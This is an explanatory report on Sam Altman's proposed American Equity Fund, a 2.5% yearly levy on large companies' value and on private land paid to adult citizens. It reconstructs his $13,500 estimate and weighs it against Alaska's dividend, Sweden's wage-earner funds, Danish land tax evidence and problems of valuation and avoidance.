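# Sam Altman's American Equity Fund: proposed taxes on corporate equity and land

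## Land taxes, citizen dividends and shared ownership before 2021

In March 2021 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund that would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies each year, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of privately held land, in dollars. The fund would make a yearly payment to every adult US citizen.

Most of the ideas in the American Equity Fund were old. The land tax goes back to the nineteenth-century writer Henry George, Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a public fund since 1982, and Swedish trade unions designed a levy payable in company shares in the 1970s. Altman had published a rougher version of the proposal in 2017.

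### Henry George and the tax on land

George was a San Francisco journalist who wanted to know why poverty persisted in the cities where wealth was growing fastest. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he traced the cause to land. He asked readers to picture a settler on an empty plain, whose plot has good soil but would sell for nothing because equally good land is free all around it. Then neighbours arrive, followed by a blacksmith, a store and a school. Eventually the plot is in the middle of a city and worth a fortune, even if its owner has never worked it.

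George argued that the community should collect that value, having created it. Owners would keep their land, their buildings and their right to sell, but the state would tax away the yearly rent of the bare site. "It is not necessary to confiscate land; it is only necessary to confiscate rent," he wrote. He expected the tax to raise enough money to abolish every other tax.

This is now called a land value tax. It is charged yearly on the value of a site, excluding buildings and other improvements. A vacant lot and the apartment block next door owe the same amount if their sites are equally valuable.

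Economists like the tax because the landowner ends up paying it. Suppose a plot brings its owner $10,000 a year in ground rent, and the government imposes a tax of $2,500 a year on the site. The owner can't pass the tax on by raising the rent to $12,500, because $10,000 was already the most anyone would pay for that location, and the tax hasn't made the location better or comparable plots scarcer. A tenant asked for more would move to one of those plots. Leaving the land idle wouldn't help the owner either, since the tax would still be due and the plot would earn nothing. So the rent stays at $10,000 and the owner keeps $7,500.

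A tax on buildings, by contrast, lowers the return on construction, so builders put up fewer of them and rents rise until construction is profitable again. Tenants therefore bear part of the tax. In the textbook formula, users pay a fraction *s* / (*s* + *d*) of a small tax, where *s* measures how strongly supply responds to price and *d* how strongly demand does. For land, *s* is close to zero, so users pay almost none of the tax. Adam Smith reached this conclusion about ground rents in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776).

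The argument requires the tax to depend on the site alone. If assessors raise the bill whenever an owner builds something, they are taxing buildings again. The burden falls on whoever owns the land when the tax is introduced, because later buyers will offer less for a taxed plot.

George meant to spend the money mainly on public purposes. Thomas Paine had proposed something closer to a citizen's dividend eight decades earlier, in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine argued that people who enclose land owe the rest of the community a ground rent. He wanted a national fund, financed by an inheritance tax, to pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50.

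### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska is the closest American example of turning natural wealth into cash for residents, though its wealth comes from oil rather than city land. Jones and Marinescu (2022) write in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* that legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million as North Slope oil production got under way in the 1970s. Voters responded in 1976 by adding a savings fund to the state constitution.

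The clause, which the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) reprints, requires at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar receipts to go into the fund. The state may use the principal only for income-producing investments. Fifty years on, those investments bring in far more money than oil does. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) reports that royalties added $535 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, while the fund's net income was $10.1 billion. The fund's audited total on 30 June was $91.9 billion. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Committed to Alaskans* (2026) gives an unaudited total of $87.9 billion a month later, a drop about the size of the state's yearly withdrawal.

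The constitution protects the fund's principal from being spent, but not its income. Realised earnings go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend through the ordinary budget. State law limits the yearly draw to 5% of the fund's average value over five fiscal years. For fiscal 2027 that average was $79.9 billion, which gives a draw of $4.0 billion. The legislature also has to vote to move earnings into the principal to protect it against inflation. In fiscal 2026 it appropriated nothing for this, so a transfer of about $1.5 billion did not happen.

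This makes Alaska's fund an endowment, which keeps its assets and pays out only part of their value each year. Endowments need a lot of capital to pay modest dividends. The July 2026 balance, divided among the roughly 685,000 people for whom the state budgeted a dividend in 2025, comes to about $128,000 per person. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) puts this year's payment at $1,200, including a one-off energy relief payment of $200.

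Under the statutory formula, the dividend should be much larger. As the Alaska Supreme Court described it in a 2017 opinion, the fund corporation adds up net income over the last five fiscal years and takes 21% of the total, and half of that goes to dividends. Residents would therefore receive slightly more than half of an average year's income. FindLaw's copy of the code still included the 21% rule in January 2025.

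From 1982 to 2015 the state paid the dividend the formula produced. Then oil revenue fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed close to half of the dividend. A serving state senator and two former senators sued and lost. The court held that the legislature's use of fund income "is subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes," as quoted in Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. The formula has been advisory ever since. Lawmakers now settle the amount in budget negotiations, as Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains.

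The dividend competes there with schools and health care for money, and it has mostly been losing. For 2025, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed roughly $3,900 per person, but the legislature approved $1,000, the smallest payment in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The payments still cost $685.3 million, more than any state department except education and health, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). They took about 18% of that year's draw from the fund, and nearly all the rest paid for government. Juneau Empire also observed that since 2020 lawmakers had approved larger dividends in election years, but in 2026, an election year, the base amount stayed at $1,000. An extra $200 brought the payment to $1,200, and it came from oil prices that the Iran war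 had pushed up, Sabbatini (2026) reported in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*.

The debate now includes whether the dividend should exist at all. Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*, reported that Walker, running for governor again in June 2026, proposed to end it with a final payment of $10,000. The eventual winner, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the fund's constitutional clause and has said he would consider a guaranteed dividend as part of a wider compromise. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column: The fiscal amendment*, urges him to reserve half of each year's draw for residents. Even Keithley, who campaigns for a constitutional dividend, proposes one that would pay about 29% less from 2028 to 2036 than the present statute provides for.

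Alaska has supplied unusually good evidence on whether a dividend makes people stop working. Because nearly everyone in the state gets the money, Jones and Marinescu could not compare Alaskans who received it with Alaskans who did not. They instead used a method called synthetic control, which compares Alaska with a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that this "synthetic Alaska" resembled the real one before the first dividend in employment, age, sex, schooling and industry. For the employment rate, the states used were Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They then measured the average gap between real and synthetic Alaska from 1982 to 2014. To see how large a gap chance alone could produce, they repeated the exercise 1,836 times with other states and other starting years.

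Employment in Alaska was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the stand-in, and about 94% of the placebo runs produced a bigger gap. The share of the population working part-time, however, rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, with the clearest increase among married women. Some of these people may have cut back from full-time work and others may have taken a first job, but the data cannot separate the two groups.

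Jones and Marinescu think two effects cancelled out. Studies of lottery winners imply that the dividend alone should have lowered the employment rate by about 1.7 points, while the resulting spending in local shops and services should have raised it by about 1.0. Sector results fit this explanation, since signs of reduced work appeared in industries that sell outside the state and were close to zero in those that serve local customers. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect on employment runs from −3.0 to +3.3 points, which includes both a 1.7-point loss and no loss. An earlier study by Feinberg and Kuehn (2018), which compared Alaskans with one another, found that people worked fewer hours when dividends were larger. Jones and Marinescu's study is therefore good evidence against a mass exit from work, but weaker evidence against a small one.

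Alaska's dividends are modest, about $3,900 a year for an average family. Nobody in Alaska paid a new tax to finance them, so the results there cannot show how a dividend funded by taxes on companies and land would affect the economy being taxed.

### Company shares in public hands

Alaska bought its shares with oil money, whereas Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, wanted companies to hand shares over. Swedish unions had successfully bargained for equal pay for equal work across the whole economy. This meant holding back wages at the most profitable firms, and the money those firms saved went to their shareholders. To address this, Meidner and two colleagues proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year to funds under union control. Their plan was published in 1975, and the confederation's congress adopted it in 1976.

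This is a share levy, a tax that a company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash. The company keeps all its money for investment. Its existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution, because they own the same number of shares but a smaller fraction of the company.

If yearly profit is a fraction *r* of the company's share value, the levy creates new shares worth 0.2*r* of the company each year, and after *n* years the original owners hold 1 / (1 + 0.2*r*)^*n* of it. At a profit rate of 10%, the new shares come to 2% a year, and the funds own half the company after 35 years. At 20%, they own half after about 18 years. Swedish employers could do the same calculation, and they saw the levy as a scheduled end to private control of large firms, which was close to what Meidner intended.

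The law parliament enacted in December 1983 was much milder. The Social Democrats, back in government, had dropped the compulsory share issue. Instead, companies paid cash through a tax on profits above a threshold and a small payroll charge, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock exchange. Each fund had to stay below 8% of the votes in any one company. Opposition was still fierce. Tens of thousands of people marched against the funds in Stockholm that October, and a press photographer photographed the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about his own bill during the parliamentary debate.

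The levies ran until 1990. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election, abolished the funds and gave much of their money to research foundations. The funds did not survive because their opponents took office and few voters would defend them. Households had received no dividend from the funds that they would miss, whereas Alaskan politicians who reduce their state's dividend face widespread complaints. Sweden never tested Meidner's own mechanism, so its experience provides little evidence of how a share levy would work in practice.

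Matt Bruenig, founder of the American think tank People's Policy Project, combined the Swedish and Alaskan ideas in *Social Wealth Fund for America* (2018). A social wealth fund is a publicly owned pool of investments whose returns go to the population. In Bruenig's version, each adult would hold one share in the national fund and receive an equal dividend, but could not sell the share.

Bruenig offered several ways to fill the fund. Government could transfer assets it already owns, borrow cheaply to buy stocks, or put in assets bought by the central bank. It could also tax capital, including by making companies issue new shares to the fund, as Meidner had wanted. Bruenig followed Alaska in setting payouts at a fixed percentage of the fund's average market value over several years, so that a stock market crash would not wipe out the next dividend.

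The drawback is that such a fund takes a long time to build. At a 4% payout rate, for example, it would need $6.25 trillion before it could pay $1,000 a year to 250 million adults.

### Altman's "American Equity", 2017

Altman published his own first proposal shortly before Bruenig's. He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young startups, and he posted *American Equity* on his blog on 27 November 2017, as Quartz reported at the time. He wrote that the United States should give all its adult citizens a share of its GDP each year. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year.

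His model was the joint-stock company, which gives many people a reason to want the same enterprise to do well. He also pointed to the Homestead Acts, which gave settlers federal farmland, and argued that money and ideas had since replaced land as the main inputs to wealth. He argued that automation would by default concentrate wealth and power in very few hands, and that a national share would spread the gains while new jobs replaced old ones. Payments could start at a few hundred dollars per citizen per year, with a long-term target of 10–20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled.

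Altman discussed funding only in a footnote, where he suggested taxing capital and labour at the same rates and eventually replacing some existing aid programmes. He did not name a new tax or a rate, and he left open whether citizens could sell their share or borrow against it.

One reply, HackerNoon's *Re: Sam Altman’s American Equity*, objected that GDP is an accounting measure and that there is no pot of money to share out. It added that Altman could have tried the scheme at OpenAI first. The accounting point is right, but governments redistribute large fractions of GDP every year through taxes and payments. Altman's post did not explain who would pay. In 2017, 10–20% of GDP was between $2 trillion and $4 trillion, while total federal revenue was about $3.3 trillion.

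## The 2021 proposal and the $13,500 estimate

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) said who would pay. He named two taxes, gave their rates and estimated what each adult would receive. He offered the plan as a "conversation starter", and several of its rules are only a sentence or two long.

### The argument

Altman expected software to do more and more of the work that people are paid to do. Within five years, he wrote, programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, and within ten they would work on assembly lines. Income would move from workers to the owners of the machines and software, or from labor to capital, and he thought most people would end up worse off unless policy changed.

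He did not think a progressive income tax could fix this. He expected that people would still have jobs, but that many of those jobs would produce little of what we now count as economic value. He therefore wanted to tax the assets he expected to hold most of the wealth: companies, especially those using AI, and land, whose supply is fixed. He used Henry George's argument for the land tax.

The essay's title refers to the other half of Altman's forecast, about prices. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the price of housing, food and education halving every two years. After ten years, these would cost a thirty-second of their original price, so $13,500 would buy as much of them as $432,000 did at the start. He didn't include falling prices in his dollar estimate, but they help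 explain why he expected so much from a payment close to the 2021 federal poverty line for one person ($12,880).

Altman gave two reasons for taking shares instead of taxing profits. The first was that companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore, and a fast-growing company may report losses for years while investors value it at billions. A profit tax would raise nothing from such a company, but a levy on its market value would raise money. The second was that citizens who received shares would want American companies to do well, just as anyone who owns a share in Amazon wants the price to rise.

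### The rules

Companies above a valuation that Altman did not specify would owe 2.5% of their market value each year. He thought the easiest way to pay would be to issue new shares. A company with 100 million shares would give the fund 2.5 million new ones, and an investor's 10% stake would fall to 9.76%. If this happened every year, the original owners would hold 78% of the company after ten years and half after 28.

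Landowners would pay an annual tax, in dollars, of 2.5% of their land's value, or $5,000 on a plot worth $200,000. Every citizen over 18 would receive dollars and company shares each year and could use them for anything.

Private companies are harder to tax this way because their shares have no market price. If only listed companies paid, others would have a reason to stay private. Altman proposed that private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years, then pay it in shares when they went public. Those that stayed private for a long time could pay in cash. To stop companies from moving abroad to escape the tax, he suggested a test based on the percentage of revenue they earn in the United States, but he didn't specify a percentage. He was more worried that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting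 it, and he offered no remedy.

Altman described two ways to value land, either using a corps of federal assessors with strong powers or relying on local governments, which already value property for their own taxes. With the second option, if too many properties in a district sold for far more or far less than the official estimate, the government would adjust the valuations of all the others there. Local taxes would use the same valuations, so a county that undervalued land to spare its residents the federal tax would also shrink its own tax base. If separating the value of land from that of buildings proved too difficult, Altman would tax both together at a lower rate.

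Under the proposal, citizens could not sell, borrow against or pledge their future distributions. Because voters might keep awarding themselves larger payments, a constitutional amendment would limit the range within which Congress could set the tax rates. Altman wanted the levy to stay well below companies' average growth rate. He assumed that company values would double in a decade, or grow by 7.2% a year, so a 2.5% levy would take about a third of that growth from existing shareholders.

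The taxes would start low and reach 2.5% only after GDP had grown by 50% from the time the law passed. Altman noted that the US economy took 13 years to grow that much before 2019. That is true of GDP in current dollars, but adjusted for inflation, it took about 20 years. The debt figures in the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) imply a GDP of about $32.5 trillion in mid-2026, a little over 40% more than in early 2021. If Congress had passed the law when the essay came out, GDP would now be close to the level that triggers the full rates, and more than half of the growth needed to reach it would have been inflation.

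### How Altman reached $13,500

Altman did not show his calculation, but it can be reconstructed from the inputs he listed. He valued US companies at about $50 trillion and assumed their value would at least double in ten years, as he said it had on average over the past century. He valued privately held land, excluding buildings, at about $30 trillion and assumed its value would roughly double too. He acknowledged that this was somewhat faster than in the past, but expected investors to pay more for land because it was one of the few assets AI could not make more plentiful.

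Altman's estimate starts with $100 trillion of companies and $60 trillion of land. He subtracted 15%, his guess at how far the new taxes would push prices down, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that raises $3.4 trillion a year. Divided among 250 million adults, it comes to $13,600 each, which Altman rounded to about $13,500.

Only $5,100 of this would be paid in dollars, with the other $8,500 in shares. Half of the total depends on the ten years of growth. At the values Altman gave for 2021, with the same 15% price fall, the payment would be $6,800.

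### Who and what he counted

Altman's rules exempt smaller companies, but his $50 trillion figure appears to include companies of every size. All listed US companies were worth $40.7 trillion at the end of 2020 and $52.3 trillion at the end of 2021, according to Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market* (2026). Exempting small listed companies might not cost the fund much, because a few very large companies account for so much of the market's value. Finaeon (2026), a financial data vendor, puts Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft at over $10 trillion combined, about an eighth of the listed total.

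Exempting private companies would matter more. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) valued corporations without publicly traded shares at $15.6 trillion in mid-2026. About $12.1 trillion of that was in S corporations, which can have no more than 100 shareholders. Many S corporations would fall below the $1 billion revenue threshold.

The revenue test could make a larger difference to the estimate. Altman counted the whole value of each company, but Finaeon estimates that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, earn roughly 40% of their revenue abroad. If Congress instead taxed each company's value in proportion to the fraction of its revenue earned in the US, the share payment could fall from $8,500 to about $5,100.

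Altman counts company-owned land twice, once as land and once as part of the owning company's share price. Nonfinancial corporations held $3.9 trillion of land at the end of 2020, according to *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Land at Market Value, Level* (2026), a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's online database. His rules do tax this land twice, so the government could collect the money. But if Congress exempted it from the land tax, the payment in his forecast year would drop by about $660. The overlap would be far larger under his fallback of taxing buildings as well, because the Federal Reserve estimates that corporate real estate, including buildings, was worth $16.6 trillion in early 2026.

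Altman divided the money among all adults, which makes the payment look too small because only citizens would receive it. The United States had about 232 million adult citizens in 2020, and dividing $3.4 trillion among them gives about $14,700 each.

### Company and land values since 2021

Company values are ahead of Altman's schedule. Siblis Research put listed US companies at $78.7 trillion on 30 September 2026. The Federal Reserve's figure for June is $77.6 trillion after subtracting exchange-traded and closed-end funds, whose holdings would otherwise be counted twice. Steady growth from $50 trillion to $100 trillion by March 2031 would have produced about $73 trillion by September 2026. To reach $100 trillion on time, the market now needs to grow by about 5.5% a year.

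The market may not double in a decade, because it does so less reliably than an average suggests. The year-end figures from Siblis Research since 1998 contain 18 ten-year periods. The market at least doubled in the eight that began between 2008 and 2015, but did not double in any of the ten that began between 1998 and 2007. In two of those ten, it ended lower than it started.

The value of land has hardly changed. No official series covers all private land, but its main parts can be added up. The value of household land is the market value of household property minus the cost of rebuilding the houses. At the end of 2021, the property was worth $38.9 trillion, according to FRED's *Households; Owner-Occupied Real Estate Including Vacant Land and Mobile Homes* (2025), and the houses $23.6 trillion, according to FRED's *Households; Residential Structures, Current Cost Basis, Market Value Levels*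 (2026), which leaves $15.3 trillion for the land. Corporations had another $4.6 trillion of land. Unincorporated businesses, such as partnerships and many farms, had $9.1 trillion, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Noncorporate Business; Land at Market Value, Level* (2026). The total is $29.0 trillion, very close to Altman's figure.

The latest figures put the total value of land at $29.9 trillion. The Federal Reserve's figures for June 2026 imply that household land has risen to $20.1 trillion, but by the end of 2025 corporate land had fallen to $1.7 trillion and other business land to $8.1 trillion. For land to reach $60 trillion by March 2031, its value would have to grow by about 16% a year.

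These land figures are rough. They are what remains after subtracting building costs, so a jump in construction prices can make land look cheaper even if the sites haven't changed. The corporate series fell below zero in 2009. Estimates based on land prices also differ widely. Larson (2015), at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, valued land in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC at about $23 trillion in 2009, including $1.8 trillion of federal land. *Data release for Accounting for land in the United States* puts private land in the same 48 states at about $35.5 trillion in 2016. If the higher estimate is right, Altman's starting figure was too low, and land could reach $60 trillion with much slower growth.

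His doubling assumption has mixed historical support. Case (2007), in *The Value of Land in the United States*, found that the value of US real estate, including buildings, rose from $3.7 trillion in 1975 to $34.7 trillion in 2005. That is a doubling about every nine years, but the period began with high inflation and ended in a housing boom. Over the next two decades, the value of land held by unincorporated businesses rose by only 73%.

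The table applies Altman's method to the three sets of values, with the 15% price fall and 250 million adults in each case.

| | Altman's 2021 values | Altman's values after ten years | Latest values (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $50 trillion | $100 trillion | $78.7 trillion |
| Land | $30 trillion | $60 trillion | $29.9 trillion |
| Yearly revenue | $1.7 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
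| Payment in shares | $4,250 | $8,500 | $6,690 |
| Payment in dollars | $2,550 | $5,100 | $2,540 |
| Total payment | $6,800 | $13,600 | $9,230 |

If companies are worth $100 trillion in 2031 and land keeps its current value, the payment that year would be about $11,000. It would also buy less than the same sum did in 2021. US consumer prices rose by more than a fifth between March 2021 and late 2025, although Altman had expected technology to make goods and services much cheaper.

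The $3.4 trillion in revenue would equal roughly two-thirds of the $5.2 trillion or so that the federal government collected in fiscal 2025. It is also about 10% of current GDP, the bottom of the range Altman set as a long-term target in 2017. He hoped the two taxes would eventually allow cuts to many others, but in his estimate, all the revenue goes to citizens, which leaves none to replace an existing tax.

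### Paying the shares out or keeping them

Altman divided a whole year's revenue among the adult population, so his fund would keep almost nothing. It would be close to a pass-through fund, which pays out each year what it takes in, whereas Alaska's fund is an endowment.

An endowment with the same revenue would pay far less at first. Suppose it invested the full $3.4 trillion each year, paid out 4% of its assets, and earned just enough to cover those payments. Each adult would receive $544 after the first year's deposit and $5,440 after the tenth. After 25 years, the payment would reach $13,600 and the fund would hold $85 trillion, as much as all US companies would be worth in Altman's forecast after the price fall. A public fund of that size would dominate the stock market, whereas Altman's version spreads the shares across 250 million accounts.

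Altman's proposal would ban people from selling their future distributions, but they could sell shares they had already received. Suppose two citizens each get $8,500 in shares a year for ten years, and share prices stay level. The one who keeps the shares ends up with $85,000 of stock, plus any dividends. The one who sells each batch on receiving it gets $85,000 in cash over the decade and owns no shares. If many people sell, the plan works mostly as a yearly cash payment, and ownership gradually returns to people with savings to invest. Under an endowment, nobody could sell their claim, so everyone would keep an equal claim on the assets, including people who need money now and would rather have the cash.

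Selling the shares would weaken the incentive Altman cared about but not remove it. The next year's payment would still depend on market values, so a 10% rise in share prices would add $850 to the seller's next distribution. A citizen who kept the shares would receive the same increase and also gain $8,500 on the existing holding.

A pass-through fund also has no reserve. When the stock market lost 42% of its value in 2008, a payment of $8,500 in shares would have shrunk to about $4,950 within a year. An endowment that based its payout on a five-year average would have reduced its payments gradually. If Congress repealed the taxes, Altman's payments would stop, but an endowment could keep paying from the assets it had already collected, as Alaska's has done while oil's contribution has dwindled.

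## Objections to the two taxes: asset prices, valuation, avoidance and law

Altman assumed that the new taxes would lower company and land prices by 15%. He gave no reason for the number, and it is probably too low. A standard pricing formula gives a fall of 38%, which would reduce the yearly payment from $13,600 to about $9,800.

### Why prices would fall

Buyers who expect to pay tax on an asset every year will offer less for it today, an effect economists call tax capitalisation. Suppose a share pays $4 a year, the payment and the share price both grow by 3% a year, and investors want a 7% return. A price of $100 gives them that return, with 4% from the payment and 3% from growth. In general, the price is *R* / (*r* − *g*), where *R* is the yearly income, *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the growth rate.

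A yearly tax at rate *t* on the share's market value lowers the return by *t*. At $100, the investor would earn only 4.5%, so they would refuse to pay that much. The price falls 38%, to *R* / (*r* − *g* + *t*) = $4 / 0.065 = $61.54.

Existing shareholders lose as much if the company pays the tax in new shares as if it paid in cash. A company that issues 2.5% more shares every year divides its profits among more of them, so the payment per share grows by about 0.5% a year instead of 3%.

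The value shareholders lose goes to the public. The first year's levy on a $61.54 share is worth $1.54. If the levy grows by 3% a year and investors discount it at 7%, all the future levies are worth $38.46 today, which is exactly how much the share price fell. But the people who own shares when investors learn of the law, including those saving for retirement, bear the cost of all those levies at once.

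The $9,800 figure comes from applying this formula to Altman's $160 trillion of assets and 250 million adults, with a 4% gap between *r* and *g*. The economists Saez and Zucman (2021), in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations’ Stock*, also used 4% to estimate the effect of a much smaller tax. The result depends heavily on the gap:

| Gap between *r* and *g* | Fall in prices | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
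| 2% | 56% | $7,100 |
| 4% | 38% | $9,800 |
| 6% | 29% | $11,300 |
| 14% | 15% | $13,600 |

For the levy to cut company values by 15%, as Altman assumed, the return investors demand would have to exceed the growth rate of those values by about 14 percentage points. He expected company values to grow by 7.2% a year, so investors would have to demand a return of about 21%, roughly twice what US shares have earned over the past century. The gap between required return and growth is smallest for companies whose profits lie mostly in the future, probably including AI companies, so the levy would reduce their share prices most.

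Introducing the taxes gradually would reduce the initial drop in asset prices. If investors knew that the full tax would start in 13 years, prices today would fall by about 23%. But when the tax started, prices would still be 38% lower than without it, so the payment to citizens would be no larger. Cutting other taxes would help more. Abolishing the 21% federal tax on corporate profits could raise after-tax profits by up to 27%, in which case company values would fall by 22% instead of 38%. But the government would have to replace that revenue, and in Altman's estimate all the new money already goes to citizens.

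### What happened to house prices in Denmark

Denmark has taxed land since 1926, and its local rates of 1.6% to 3.4% of assessed value are close to Altman's 2.5%. In 2007 the government merged 270 municipalities into 98, and each merged municipality had to adopt a single land tax rate. The rate rose in 139 areas, by 0.34 percentage points on average, and fell in 105.

*Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou, 2017) compared 211,209 home sales from before, during and after the change. By 2007, each extra krone of yearly tax had lowered the price of a home by about 43 kroner. That is what buyers would subtract if they expected the tax to last forever and discounted future payments at 2.3% a year. This rate is within the range of real interest rates at which Danish households could borrow and save, about 2% to 3%, so Høj and colleagues concluded that sellers had borne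 the whole tax. They advised governments to change land taxes in small steps, because a large change would cost whoever owned the land at the time a lot of money.

Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and found no effect on prices. They tracked repeat sales of homes through 2019 and compared neighbouring municipalities that started with different tax rates. They rule out full capitalisation at any discount rate below 8%, and suggest that Danish rent rules, which often let landlords add tax increases to the rent, may have kept prices up.

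The second study has the stronger design, because neighbouring towns were more likely to go through the housing boom of those years in the same way. If it is right, land prices might fall less than Altman expected and the fund would collect more. But tenants and later buyers would then pay part of the tax, contrary to Henry George's argument for taxing land. Neither study tested an increase as large as a new 2.5% tax, which is about seven times the average Danish increase.

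### Valuing land and private companies

Buyers usually pay a single price for a building and the land under it. To tax only the land, an assessor has to estimate the building's value and subtract it, which magnifies mistakes. Suppose a home sells for $500,000 and the building is worth $300,000. The land is then worth $200,000, and a 2.5% tax on it is $5,000. An assessor who values the building 10% too low will value the land at $230,000 and charge $5,750, which is 15% too much.

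Denmark manages this with statistical models based on sales, which individual valuers can adjust. Even so, new assessments in 2008 raised the average assessed land value of the homes that Høj and colleagues studied by 50% in a year, and the increases varied widely between homes. A 50% rise would increase a $5,000 tax bill to $7,500.

Private companies are harder to value. This problem arose in 2026, when California debated Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' net worth. In *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent*, Walczak of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposed the measure, examined its valuation rules. By default, a private company was valued at its book value plus 7.5 times its average yearly profit. A startup with a book value of $200 million and no profits would therefore be valued at $200 million, even if investors had just valued it at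 $10 billion. To prevent this, the measure generally used the price from any funding round in the previous two years as a minimum. An owner whose company had collapsed since then would need strong evidence to avoid paying tax on value that no longer existed.

The fiercest argument was over founders' voting shares, which often carry many more votes than ordinary shares. One clause of the California measure presumed that an owner's stake was at least as large as their percentage of the votes. Tony Xu of DoorDash owned 2.6% of the company but controlled 57.6% of the votes, so Walczak calculated that Xu could owe $2.62 billion on shares worth $2.41 billion, though he thought Xu would almost certainly win an appeal. Brian Galle, who helped write the measure, said in SFGATE's *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things* that the state would tax only the market value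 of the shares. The valuation firm Stout thought the text was far from clear on this, but saw a strong case for Galle's reading where founders could freely convert their shares into ordinary ones.

A share levy avoids most of these problems. If a company issues 2.5 new shares for every 100 it already has, the public gets the same fraction whether the company is worth $1 billion or $10 billion. Saez and Zucman make this point about their own tax, which companies could also pay in shares. Founders would not need to find cash either. Dylan Field, the head of the software company Figma, complained to Fortune (2025) that founders could not pay the California tax in company stock. Saez and Zucman also propose an option for a private company whose single owner doesn't want new shareholders. The government would record a growing stake on paper and collect the money when the owner sells or the company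 goes public.

Officials would still have to decide which companies are large enough to owe the levy, and value those that pay in cash. Congress would also have to choose what kind of shares the fund receives. If a founder owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and every other share has one vote, the founder has 53% of the votes. Ten years of levies paid in one-vote shares would reduce that to 46%, but the founder would keep the 53% majority if the company could pay in non-voting shares.

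### Moving assets and companies out of reach

William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, discussed the proposal with Altman at a seminar in early 2022. According to the transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Gale loved the idea of making everybody an owner but expected people to move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a yacht does not grow in value or produce a runaway fortune. Another answer is that the company owes the levy no matter who owns it, so it still issues the same number of new shares if investors sell theirs to buy gold.

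For the same reason, a shareholder can't avoid the tax by moving. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, reportedly cut ties with California before the date Proposition 40 would have used to determine residency. Under Altman's plan, their company would owe the same amount wherever they lived.

Companies could also reduce the levy by replacing shares with debt. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has no debt and owes a levy of $2.5 billion. If it borrows $40 billion to buy back its own shares, the remaining shares are worth about $60 billion and the levy falls to $1.5 billion, although the business hasn't changed. Saez and Zucman suggest taxing corporate bonds at the same rate to remove this incentive. A bond tax would also ease Altman's worry about payouts to shareholders, though it would not stop a company from paying out cash it already has.

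A company can also move its headquarters abroad to avoid the tax. Saez and Zucman would prefer the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt their tax together, since companies based there make up over 90% of the world's stock market value. Their 0.2% rate would raise about $180 billion a year, including about $60 billion in the United States. Altman's rate is 12.5 times as high, so a company would gain far more by leaving.

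Saez and Zucman propose that a country acting alone tax foreign companies in proportion to their local sales. At Altman's rate, a Japanese carmaker with 20% of its sales in the United States would owe 0.5% of its market value. Foreign companies would pay in cash through the corporate income tax, rather than in shares.

Scaling the levy only for foreign companies would leave American companies a reason to move abroad. One that makes half its sales at home would owe 2.5% if it stayed and 1.25% if it left. Saez and Zucman rely on rules against changing nationality to prevent this, and note that no company has left the United States this way since the government tightened its rules in 2016. Scaling the levy by US sales for every company would remove the incentive, because a company would owe the same amount wherever it was based. It would also shrink the tax base, since large American companies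 earn so much of their revenue abroad.

Altman told the seminar that companies already report revenue by region, but admitted that at least one country would probably invite them to relocate. Gale thought the international problems were solvable, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on the income they earn in the country. Land can't move, but its owners can lobby for low valuations.

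Wealth taxes in Europe have a poor record of raising money. Twelve members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, taxed personal wealth in 1990, but only four still did in 2017. France's tax raised about €5 billion a year, or 0.2% of GDP, before the government replaced it in 2018 with a tax on real estate alone. Altman hoped to raise about 10% of today's US GDP. But the European taxes fell on individuals, and many exempted business owners' stakes in their own companies, so their low revenue is weak evidence of how much a levy on companies would raise. Saez and Zucman partly blame the repeals on the difficulty of valuing some assets and on the hardship of people who owned expensive property but had little cash. Altman's land tax would create the same cash problem, because owners must pay it in dollars.

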